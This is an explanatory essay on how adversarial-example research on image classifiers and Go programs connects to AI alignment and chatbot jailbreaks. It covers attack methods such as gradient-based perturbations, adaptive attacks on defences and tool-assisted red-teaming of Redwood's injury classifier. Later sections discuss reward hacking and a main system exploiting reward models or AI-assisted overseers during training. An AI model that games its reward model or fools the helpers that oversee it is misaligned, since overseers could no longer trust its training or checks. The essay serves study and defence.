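# How language-model jailbreaks reconnected adversarial-example research to AI alignment

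## How image classifiers are fooled, and why defences kept failing (2013 to 2022)

An adversarial example is an input chosen, by search or optimisation, to make a machine-learning model behave wrongly. Most early research concerned image classifiers, which assign labels such as "car" or "ostrich" to pictures. An attacker changes the pixels so slightly that a person notices nothing, and the classifier gives a wrong label with high confidence. For about ten years researchers proposed such attacks and defences against them, while many people in AI safety thought the work had little to do with their own problem of how to give advanced AI systems the right goals.

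In 2023, the methods attackers used to find altered pictures that fool image classifiers began to work on chatbots. An attacker could take a request for dangerous instructions that a chatbot had refused, add a meaningless string of characters to the end, and get the chatbot to comply. The string doesn't argue for the request or disguise it, and a human reader would skip over it.

Both cases share some vocabulary. In this literature, an *aligned model* is a language model that its developers have fine-tuned to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, a narrower meaning than a model with good goals. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that makes a chatbot comply with a request it was trained to refuse. A *threat model* specifies what the attacker knows, may change and wants. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has the model's weights, the numbers set during training. In a *black-box* attack, the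 attacker lacks the weights and can at most send inputs and look at the outputs. An attack *transfers* when it succeeds against a model other than the one it was built on. A *universal perturbation* is one fixed change that causes errors on many inputs, whereas an ordinary perturbation is tailored to a single picture.

### Gradient descent on the input

An image classifier receives a picture x as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. It computes a score for every class and picks the class with the highest score. During training, a loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how far the scores are from the correct label y, where θ are the classifier's weights. The training software computes the gradient of the loss, which measures how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. It then moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times.

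The attacker runs the same procedure with the roles exchanged. The weights stay fixed, and the software computes how much the loss would change if each *pixel* moved a little. The attacker then moves the pixels in the direction that raises the loss (formally, this is gradient descent on the negative of the loss). To keep the picture looking the same, the attacker limits the size of the change δ:

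maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The size of a change δ can be measured in several ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a limit of ε = 8/255 lets every value move by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, so a large change to a few pixels can count the same as small changes to many.

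Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They chose a wrong label for an image and searched for the smallest change that would make the network assign it. For every network they studied and every picture they tried, they found a change that people could hardly see. In one group of altered photographs, every image was classified as "ostrich".

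Random noise is far less effective. When the team added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could barely read them, the classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as strong reduced its accuracy to zero. The adversarial examples also transferred to other networks, though unevenly. Changes computed for one small network made a second, slightly smaller network err on 20.3% of the digits, while random noise 1.5 times as strong caused no errors. Changes computed for the second network made the first err on only 6.6%. Some examples even fooled networks trained on an entirely separate set of pictures.

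The optimiser in that first work was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the *fast gradient sign method*:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The symbol ∇ₓL is the gradient with respect to the pixels, and the method uses only the sign of each entry. Every pixel changes by exactly ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. Goodfellow and his co-authors tried this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25 and pixel values from 0 to 1. People can still easily read the altered digits. A simple linear classifier got 99.9% of them wrong, and a stronger neural network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes.

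A linear classifier shows how such small changes can have a large effect. Suppose it computes a score by multiplying each of 10,000 inputs by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1 and adding the results, and that ε is 0.01. The attacker raises each input that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers each input that has a negative weight by 0.01. Each change adds 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 to the score, so together they raise it by 10. If the directions are chosen at random instead, most of the contributions cancel. What remains grows only with the square root of the number of inputs, so the score typically shifts by 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. No input moves by more than 0.01 in either case, yet the attacker's shift is a hundred times larger. With n inputs the ratio is √n, so the attacker's advantage over random changes grows with the number of pixels.

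Deep networks are not linear, and one straight step can miss the worst point in the allowed region. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore relied on *projected gradient descent*, which takes many small sign steps in a row:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size. The projection Π moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε from its original value back to that limit. The attacker usually starts from a random point inside the allowed region and can repeat the search from another.

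The search may still have missed a stronger attack. To check, the team ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The runs ended at many peaks, far apart from one another, but the loss was nearly the same at all of them. Mądry and his colleagues conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than this, though an isolated higher peak could still exist.

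### What the classifier responds to

Goodfellow and colleagues believed that the linear case explained the whole phenomenon. Engineers build networks out of nearly linear parts because such networks are easy to train, and on this view, this gives them the weakness of linear classifiers. The success of the one-step attack supported the theory. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its premise directly. Many networks are piecewise linear, which means that the space of inputs divides into regions and the network is exactly linear inside each. If the theory were right, a picture and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. Instead, the path to the adversarial version crossed more region boundaries than a path in a random direction. The one-step attack therefore works even though a deep network is not simply a linear classifier near a given picture.

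Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the cause lies in the data. In their view, pictures contain *non-robust features*, which are patterns that predict the correct label well but that people cannot make sense of and a tiny change can reverse. Training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns any pattern that helps.

For evidence, they altered each picture in a dataset slightly so that a classifier assigned it a randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. A picture of a dog, for example, might be altered to be classified as "cat" and then labelled "cat". To a person, nearly every label was now wrong, yet a new network trained on these pictures classified ordinary, unaltered pictures well. It could not have learned to do so from the visible content, so the tiny alterations must carry real information about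 the classes. In the reverse experiment, ordinary training on pictures that kept only the robust features produced a fairly robust network.

This account makes transfer unsurprising, since two networks that learn from similar data will pick up many of the same patterns. It also implies that the network has done what it was trained to do, and that the fault is a mismatch between what people mean by robustness and the patterns that help the network fit the data. Ilyas and colleagues called this mismatch "misalignment".

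Two papers challenge parts of this account. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that the patterns should be called "features". It argues that if they were as useful as natural features, a network could learn good general-purpose representations from them alone, not just the labels of one task. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) points to "adversarial bugs", which are adversarial examples that do not directly use such patterns and look more like blind spots in one particular set of weights. These objections limit how much the theory covers, but they do not invalidate the experiment with the wrong labels, which remains the best evidence that at least some adversarial changes contain patterns the classifier uses.

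### Adversarial training

The obvious defence is *adversarial training*, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to give the correct answer on the attacked inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with the one-step sign method, and their network's error rate on examples made that way fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained two networks on pictures with random noise of the same size, and these still got 86.2% and 90.4% of the adversarial digits wrong. This fits the arithmetic above, because random changes mostly cancel out and so give the network little training against changes in the harmful direction.

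Mądry and colleagues wrote the defence as a single min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average, over pictures x with labels y, of [ the maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker seeks the inner maximum and the developer the outer minimum. In practice, the software attacks a batch of training pictures with projected gradient descent, updates the weights to classify the altered pictures correctly, and repeats the process on the next batch using the new weights. If the loss stays low even at the inner maximum, no change within the limit can fool the model on those pictures. The formula is appealing because it defines the goal without depending on a particular attack or defence. But nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so the developer trains against the best attack available and hopes it comes close.

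The resulting MNIST network kept an accuracy above 89% against the strongest attacks the team tried. Accuracy under attack was 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The team also found that a network needs much more capacity to resist attack than to classify normal pictures. They concluded that secure neural networks were "within reach" and invited others to attack their models. That was optimistic for CIFAR-10, where the network still got more than half of the pictures wrong under attack.

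### Three reviews of broken defences

Many researchers looked for defences that needed less computation than adversarial training or worked better. Three reviews published between 2017 and 2020 found serious flaws in their proposals. Nicholas Carlini, who later warned alignment researchers about the same pattern of failed defences, co-wrote all three.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten *detectors* from the first seven papers to propose any. A detector tries to recognise an adversarial picture so that the system can reject it instead of trying to label it correctly. Six of the ten did much worse than people had believed, even against an attacker who did not know that a detector existed. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, five of the ten gave no protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

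One of the detectors adds an eleventh class, "adversarial", to the ten digits and trains the network to use it. It caught 98.5% of the attacks made without knowledge of it. Carlini and Wagner then ran their usual attack on this network, aiming for a wrong digit. The attack succeeded every time and needed changes only 10% larger than before. For a detector that was a separate program, they combined the classifier and the detector into one mathematical function and attacked that, with the same success. An attack designed with knowledge of the particular defence is called an *adaptive attack*. The detectors had relied on properties of the attacks then in use that other adversarial examples need not have.

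A defence can also look strong because it makes the gradient useless, so the attacker's search fails even though adversarial examples still exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one year of a leading conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on this effect. Some passed the picture through a step with no usable derivative, such as a filter to clean it up. The researchers ran the filter as normal but left it out when they computed the gradient, which works because the filter's output closely resembles its input. Other defences changed the picture at random before classifying it, so the researchers averaged the gradient over many random draws. Where a long chain of computation made the gradient vanish or explode, they rewrote the problem in different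 variables.

With these tools they fully defeated six of the seven defences and partly defeated the other. Without added adversarial training, the six kept accuracies between 0 and 9%. The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients were both forms of adversarial training. The one by Mądry's team kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, in line with the team's claim.

The review also lists symptoms that should make an author suspicious of a good result:

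- a one-step attack does better than one with many steps
- a black-box attack does better than a white-box attack
- random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient search missed
- the attack still fails sometimes when it may change the picture without limit

The last of these is the simplest. An attacker who is allowed to replace the whole picture can always get a wrong label, so if an attack fails under those conditions, the attack is broken.

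By 2020 most authors had accepted that they needed adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimated that almost no defences had an adaptive test in 2017, a third had one in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defences from the three main machine-learning conferences and broke every one.

One of the thirteen defences changes the network so that each layer keeps only its largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the picture alters which values are kept, so the loss changes abruptly and the gradient at one point doesn't show how the loss behaves nearby. The original paper reported 50.0% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 for a version that also used adversarial training. Tramèr's team averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near the picture and reduced the accuracy to 0.16%.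 Adversarial training alone gives far higher accuracy under attack, so adding the defence had made the model weaker.

Another defence was a detector that relied on adversarial pictures reacting to random noise differently from normal ones. It reportedly caught 71.4% of attacks. To attack it, the team took a normal picture from a different class and adjusted the adversarial picture until its class scores matched those of the normal one. The detector then caught 17% of attacks in one configuration and 10% in another. When the team made the scores match under noise as well, the detector caught no attacks, though it still flagged some normal pictures as adversarial.

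Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the tools for a proper test already existed but that researchers were using them badly. Researchers typically took an attack that had beaten an earlier defence and ran it against a new one without asking whether it suited the new one. Tramèr and colleagues also concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences.

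Tramèr's team picked defences to illustrate different ideas, so their success against all thirteen does not give a failure rate for the whole field. But they fixed the list before they knew the results, and the 2018 review covered every defence at the conference that met its criteria. Twelve of the thirteen defence teams also acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the thirteenth did not reply. Defences kept failing partly because, as Athalye and colleagues note, one successful attack is enough to refute a defence, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

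### Randomised smoothing

A mathematical guarantee would end this cycle. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) improved a method that provides one. The method turns any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. To classify a picture x, g adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, records the label that f gives, and repeats this many times with fresh noise. It then returns the most common label.

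The guarantee comes from the overlap between two clouds of noisy pictures. If an attacker shifts x by a small δ, the whole cloud around x shifts by δ too. When the shift is small compared with the width of the cloud, the old and new clouds nearly coincide, and the votes cannot change much whatever f is. Cohen and his co-authors worked out exactly how much they can change. Suppose that the winning class gets at least a share p₁ of the votes and every other class at most p₂. Then g gives the same label for every change whose ℓ2 length is less than

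R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and a vote of 90% to 10%, R is about 0.64. With 99% to 1% it rises to about 1.16. The worst possible f turns out to be a linear classifier whose boundary lies at right angles to δ. Since such an f might be the one in use, nobody can prove a larger radius from the votes alone.

For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the team reported these results:

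| ℓ2 radius of the guarantee | Correct with a guarantee | Correct on normal pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A radius of 1.0 is enough to change 100 pixels by 25 steps out of 255. For comparison, an undefended ImageNet network in the 2018 review, which had a different design, classified 78.0% of normal pictures correctly. More noise gives a larger radius but also wipes out detail that the classifier needs, so the right-hand column falls as the left-hand one grows. Nobody can calculate a neural network's vote shares exactly, so the user has to estimate them by running the network many times on each picture. The guarantee therefore holds with high probability, not certainty.

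Despite those drawbacks, the defender gets a guarantee that no later attack can overturn, which none of the broken defences could offer. But the guarantee covers only changes below a certain ℓ2 length. It does not cover an attacker who rotates the picture or sends a different one.

### Progress on CIFAR-10 and its price

After the reviews, researchers needed a common test. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that runs a fixed set of four attacks, called AutoAttack, on each model and records how often the model still classifies images correctly. Its main ranking uses the CIFAR-10 image dataset with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, which means an attack can change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its full range.

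The series starts in 2017 with Mądry's model, at the 46% his team measured using its own attacks. By 2023 a model by Wang and colleagues had reached 70.69%, according to *Auto-ART* (2026), a study of automated robustness testing. Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) gives 75.28% for the most robust model on the leaderboard, published by Amini and colleagues in 2024. That is the latest figure, and the leaderboard's newest entry also dates from 2024. The top place is somewhat uncertain. The captions to Bunzel's charts put the highest robust accuracy at 64%, which cannot be right if Wang's model scored over 70%, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a model by Bartoldson first. Whichever model leads, the best ones now classify roughly three in four attacked pictures correctly.

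These scores are upper limits on robustness, because AutoAttack is a fixed procedure and a better attack can only lower them. Adversarial training has so far held up well against stronger attacks, as the 2018 review found. But Tramèr's team concluded that adapting an attack to a particular defence cannot be automated, and that applies to a leaderboard too.

Seven years of work took robust accuracy from under half to about three quarters, for tiny photographs in ten classes and changes that people can hardly see. Robust models also lost ordinary accuracy, which papers rarely report because they compare robust models with each other. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with undefended ones. On the main CIFAR-10 contest, the robust models averaged 87.49% on normal pictures, about 12 points below the best undefended model at 99.50%, partly because the robust models use older designs. Against undefended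 networks of the same or a closely related design, the average loss was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it was 17.5 points, or 14 for the few models that had an undefended counterpart of exactly the same design. The leading robust model on CIFAR-10 scores 93.6% on normal pictures.

If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a classifier that stops using brittle patterns should lose some accuracy, because those patterns help predict the label.

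### Attackers who do not need tiny changes

Some of the sharpest criticism came from inside the field. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), co-written by Ian Goodfellow, the inventor of the sign method, argued that most papers on defences studied "toy games" with no connection to a real security problem. It objected to the threat model in nearly every defence paper, which assumed an attacker who receives a picture at random and may change it only by an amount too small to matter to a person. The papers justified this assumption on security grounds, but seldom named anyone who would have to attack within that limit.

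Gilmer and his co-authors sorted attackers by what they may do. The most restricted attacker must make a change that nobody can detect, even next to the original. A second kind may change a given input freely as long as its content survives. A third may submit anything that does not arouse suspicion, and a fourth anything that carries a certain payload, as with malware that must still run. The least restricted attacker may submit anything.

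Real attackers rarely need their changes to be invisible. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past a program that recognises the broadcast, but the viewers want to see the match and will put up with a cropped picture or a film of a television screen. Illegal streamers already use these methods, and a defence against invisible changes to pixels would not stop them. The paper also looked for cases where an attack must go unnoticed. An advertisement that secretly gives orders to a voice assistant might be one, but only if a person is listening and the device does not confirm the order aloud.

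The criticism was aimed at the inference that robustness against small changes provides security. That inference is hard to defend for most of the image papers, and the broken defences make matters worse, because researchers had spent years failing to stop attacks that few real attackers used. The criticism did not apply to older work on spam and malware, where the attackers were real and their constraints well understood, or to the use of small perturbations to study how networks generalise.

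A person who types a jailbreak into a chatbot is near the least constrained end of this scale. Nobody else has to read the prompt, so the attacker can make it look as odd as they like, provided it still conveys the request.

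## How AI safety researchers judged robustness research before language-model jailbreaks (2016 to early 2023)

Fewer researchers worked on AI safety than on building and breaking image defences. Much of the safety work was on *alignment*, the problem of getting an advanced AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend. Many safety researchers saw little use for research on altered images, but the two fields had shared ideas since at least 2016 and soon shared authors too.

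### Adversarial examples as reward hacking

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed five research problems about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from how people design or train a system. The paper supported work on security but treated it as a separate subject. It still mentioned adversarial examples as a cause of reward hacking.

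A reward function is a score that a system learns to maximise. The system hacks the function when it scores well in a way the designer did not want. For instance, a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess could close its eyes. Some goals are too abstract to write as a formula, so designers may train a neural network to do the scoring. Amodei and his co-authors pointed out that such a network can have adversarial examples too.

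The mathematics is almost the same as for pictures. Let R be the scoring network and x the situation that the AI system brings about. With R fixed, the system looks for the x with the highest R(x), just as an image attacker holds a network fixed and looks for the altered picture with the highest loss. If R wrongly gives some strange situation a very high score, a good search will tend to find it. This can happen without an outside attacker, and no limit ε keeps the search close to ordinary inputs.

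Amodei and colleagues suggested adversarial training as only a partial remedy for reward hacking, since they saw adversarial examples as "just one manifestation" of it. They also proposed a more active reward function that would search for situations the AI system rates highly but a person rates low.

John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, who had co-written that list, helped write another one five years later. Their new co-authors were Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher at Berkeley, and Nicholas Carlini, who had co-written the three reviews of broken image defences. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) made robustness and alignment two of its four main problems and linked them. If one network defines what counts as a good outcome and another learns to maximise it, they argued, training rewards the second for finding the first one's errors. They therefore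 recommended that developers make learned reward functions adversarially robust and test them regularly for loopholes.

Paul Christiano, who also co-wrote the 2016 list, worked in both fields. In 2018 he co-wrote *Unrestricted adversarial examples* with Carlini, Goodfellow and others, and in January 2019 he published the essay "Worst-case guarantees". He also proposed a project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that tried to make a language system extremely reliable. The paper on that project, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), cites Goodfellow's 2014 paper on the sign method, Christiano's essay and a 2021 post by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger together when it introduces adversarial training.

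Other safety researchers also argued for adversarial training. Barnes (2021), in *Some thoughts on why adversarial training might be useful*, noted that a model may have learned a crude shortcut that happens to work on its training data. Attacks can find cases where the shortcut differs from the intended behaviour, which is useful even if nothing important depends on those cases. One of her examples was an image classifier that relies on high-frequency noise, which is close to what Ilyas and colleagues had called a non-robust feature. A day later, Dan H (2021) put adversarial training in the title of the second issue of the *ML Safety Newsletter*, which he wrote to bring safety research to a wider machine-learning audience.

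### Whether capable systems become robust by themselves

One reason to ignore adversarial examples was the hope that they would go away. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, an essay from the research nonprofit FAR AI, Gleave and McLean (2023) wrote that the safety community had "often assumed" this would happen as systems became more capable and general. On this view, a classifier that a little noise can fool has not learned to recognize what people see in a picture, and a better one will.

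Some evidence supported the hope that more capable models would be more robust. Mądry's team had found that larger networks resist attack better. An article from the Future of Life Institute (2017) made the same point and said attackers were still ahead but defenders were "starting to catch up". Gleave and McLean themselves noted that pre-training makes image classifiers more robust. But no image classifier was far better than people at everything it did, so the hope was hard to test on images.

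Go was a better test. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They expected it to be unusually hard to exploit because it is superhuman by a wide margin and learned by playing against itself, which should already have exposed weaknesses that are easy to find.

KataGo's neural network suggests likely moves and estimates the chance of winning from a position. Before each move, the program uses both to search through possible continuations. The number of *visits* measures how much it searches. The team estimates that with 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

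The attacker in this threat model has no special powers on the board and can only place stones or pass. Off the board, the attacker can run KataGo's network on any position but cannot see its weights, an arrangement between white-box and black-box. The team trained an opponent, the *adversary*, as follows:

- They started its network from random weights and had it play against a frozen copy of KataGo.
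- It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
- When it looked ahead, it used its own network for its own moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies.
- It first played early, weak versions of KataGo. When it won often enough, the team switched to later versions, and finally to versions that searched more.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules in use. It was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The team then added a rule that stops KataGo from passing too soon, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the repaired version.

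So they repeated the attack on the repaired version and got a different adversary, which gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captures the whole ring. Training it took about 14% of KataGo's training compute. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo with 4,096 visits per move. In smaller tests of 50 games each, it won 82% against a million visits per move and 72% against ten million. At ten million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on good consumer hardware. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

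The adversary loses to human amateurs, but people can learn its strategy. One of the paper's authors, a Go expert, studied its games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would normally be hopeless against a professional. The adversary itself did less well against two other superhuman programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

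In December 2022 KataGo's developers responded with mild adversarial training, starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the adversary won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network with just 32 visits. Wang's team then trained the adversary for about half as long again, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same network with 4,096 visits, using a slightly different form of the ring attack. Image researchers had often seen a defence stop a fixed attack but fail once the attacker adapted to it. However, the new attack needed more compute for each percentage point of wins, so Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more adversarial training could make exploiting KataGo require too much compute to be practical.

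These games refute the simple version of the hope, that a system far better than people at a task will also be hard to fool at it. They are weaker evidence about general systems. Wang and colleagues conceded that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and KataGo lost less often when it searched more. Gleave and McLean, one of whom had managed the Go project, thought that a system with both broad abilities and human-level skill might be robust, even though neither is enough alone. But they also pointed out that people have general intelligence and can still fall for extreme manipulation, as when cult members give up their possessions or freedom.

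### From pixel changes to rare catastrophes

Another objection was that robustness matters, but the published papers studied the wrong kind. Most of them dealt with pixel changes smaller than some bound ε, such as 8/255, and no plausible AI catastrophe begins with changes like these. Hendrycks and colleagues made a mild form of this objection when they urged researchers not to focus too heavily on any one simplification. Gleave and McLean acknowledged that most work on adversarial examples concerned settings very different from those that matter for alignment.

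Critics on alignment forums made the complaint more bluntly. They argued that papers about small perturbations routinely included claims that the work would help with safety or alignment, and that these claims were nearly always wrong. They also argued that adversarial training removes only the failures researchers can find, and that a model trained against one attack often remains weak against another.

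This was a fair criticism of the usual threat model, and Gilmer and colleagues had said much the same from inside the field. Part of the trouble was that papers had different aims. Carlini (2022), in *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, distinguished between general-purpose robustness, robustness against the worst possible attack and robustness against practical attacks. A safety researcher who worries about rare disasters cares most about the worst case, so the limit on pixel changes is incidental. The min-max problem from the image papers still makes sense if the attacker can choose any input and the loss counts catastrophes.

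Redwood's project was an attempt at this version. In their conference slides, Ziegler and colleagues separated low-stakes settings, where no single action is catastrophic and average performance is what counts, from high-stakes ones, where a developer must avoid worst-case failures. They wanted to practise on a task that was easy to judge. A language model reads three sentences of a story and proposes a fourth, and a classifier rejects the proposal if it introduces a physical injury to any character. An injury that gets through represents a catastrophe. The attacker may write any story, not just make small changes to an existing one.

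The team first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets drawn from fan fiction. They then attacked it in three rounds, and after each round trained a new classifier on everything collected so far:

1. Contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand. They could submit one only if they believed it contained an injury and the classifier gave it an injury score below 0.05. Labellers then checked which ones did contain an injury.
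2. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, paraphrased successful examples, which gave 12,514 more.
3. Contractors rewrote snippets with the help of a special tool, for another 4,904.

Like the image attacks, the tool used gradients. A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers called an embedding. The tool used gradients to measure how strongly the classifier's injury score depended on each embedding, and highlighted the tokens that mattered most. When a contractor clicked on a token, the tool offered plausible replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the score. This automated part of the search, while the contractor made sure that the sentence still described an injury.

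| | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary snippets | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

The last row comes from 100,033 ordinary snippets. All the classifiers used a very strict threshold, which wrongly rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. Even so, human judges found the filtered stories about as good as the unfiltered ones.

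On ordinary stories, both classifiers miss fewer than one injury in a thousand and do not differ measurably on this test. Adversarial training doubled the attacker's work, but a developer who measured only average performance would not see that improvement. A contractor with the tool can still defeat the better classifier in under half an hour, so the project fell well short of its goal of avoiding even a single catastrophic failure.

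The final classifier's failures did seem less blatant than the original's. One failure of the original classifier implied that a character had just lost his only hand, while one from the final classifier hinted that someone's father had died before the scene. The comparison used only ten snippets per classifier, rated by one researcher. Team members who used the tool also constructed more blatant failures than the contractors had, so the classifiers may have been less safe than the contractors' results suggested.

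The Redwood researchers later called the tone of *High-Stakes Alignment via Adversarial Training*, the post that presented the paper to the alignment community, "overly positive considering our somewhat weak results". Their update accompanies BlueDot Impact's recording of the post. The experiment is still a poor reason to give up on adversarial training, because the classifier was small even for its time. The team expected a larger one to do substantially better, but to leave them in much the same situation.

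Some safety researchers worried instead that adversarial training mainly makes models more capable, since a model that stops making mistakes is a better product. Anyone who fears that AI capabilities are advancing too fast would then see this as a drawback. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Dan H asked researchers who claim their work helps safety more than capability to show this by experiment. One counterargument is that people learn to find a model's failures through practice, and won't gain that skill automatically as models improve. In Redwood's experiment, robustness improved while performance on ordinary stories stayed the same, which gives the worry little support. But the original classifier already missed almost nothing at that threshold, so its performance on ordinary stories could hardly have improved.

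### A crowded field and the problem of goals

People who choose research topics for their social value often ask how neglected a problem is, because they expect one more researcher to add little to a crowded field. By that measure, image robustness looked unattractive. The speaker in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a later talk hosted by FAR AI, said researchers had produced "hundreds and thousands of papers" on defences. Yet progress was slow. Gleave and McLean cited a leading 2022 defence for ImageNet photographs that guaranteed 77.8% accuracy against very small changes, but only 54.6% against changes three times as large. The best undefended classifier at the time scored 91.0% on normal pictures.

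This argument was stronger for pictures than for robustness in general. Gleave and McLean noted that attacks without a size limit and attacks on highly capable systems might still be neglected. Ten years of failure also did not rule out later success. Gleave and McLean recalled that codebreakers defeated almost every cipher for decades, until modern ciphers such as the Advanced Encryption Standard, adopted in 2001, withstood all practical attacks. Nobody knows whether machine learning will follow the same course.

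The most serious objection concerned what makes AI dangerous in the first place. A system that misreads an altered picture has made a stupid mistake, whereas the disaster that alignment researchers feared was a very capable system competently pursuing the wrong goal. From that point of view, a user who tricks a model is a security problem, and the 2016 list had put security to one side. (Whether misuse by users could itself be catastrophic became a dispute in its own right at the end of 2023.)

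Gleave and McLean agreed with much of this. They did not expect that someone exploiting an AI system would directly cause a catastrophe, and thought that a well-aligned system might be tolerably safe even if it could be fooled. Their main concern was the *helper* models that most alignment plans use to train or check a powerful *main system*. If the main system can exploit a helper, it may come out of training with the wrong goals and still pass its checks.

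The clearest case is a reward model, a helper that learns from human ratings and then scores the main system's answers during training. The main system improves by finding answers that score highly, and some of those will be errors in the reward model. Gleave and McLean noted that reward models for language give high scores even to gibberish. To limit this, developers commonly subtract a penalty and train the main system to

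maximise the average of R(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here R(y) is the reward model's score for an answer y, π is the main system's distribution over answers, and π₀ is the distribution it started from. KL measures how far π is from π₀, and β sets the size of the penalty. The penalty works roughly like the limit ε in an image attack. It keeps the search near familiar inputs, where the network's output is more reliable, but it doesn't correct the network's errors.

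The main system need not be clever to do this. In the Go experiments, according to Gleave and McLean, an adversary that started from random weights was winning decisively after 0.3% as much training as the original KataGo had received, and after 6% as much for the repaired version. Much of the danger therefore depends on whether training rewards the main system for fooling the helper. They rated five kinds of helper by their own judgement:

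| Role of the helper | Ability of the main system to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model that scores the main system | Medium | High | High |
| Oversight with AI assistance, such as debate between models | Medium | High | High |
| Source of behaviour for the main system to imitate | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation model that repeatedly consults copies of itself to improve | High | Low | Medium |
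| Tool that tests or inspects the main system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Checks at the end of training look fairly safe in this table, because the main system gets no reward for passing them. But Gleave and McLean doubted that a company would discard a very expensive model after one failed check. It would more likely adjust the training and test again, and each new attempt is another chance to produce a model that passes the check without being any better.

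This answers the objection about goals, because even someone who cares only about a model's goals has to care whether the networks that shape and inspect those goals can be fooled. Gleave and McLean acknowledged that part of the answer was old, since reward hacking had been on the list of safety problems since 2016. They added the evidence from Go and the claim that a range of alignment problems were versions of one that robustness researchers had failed to solve in a decade of trying. Researchers still had to judge how far evidence about image classifiers and Go programs applied to an AI overseer.

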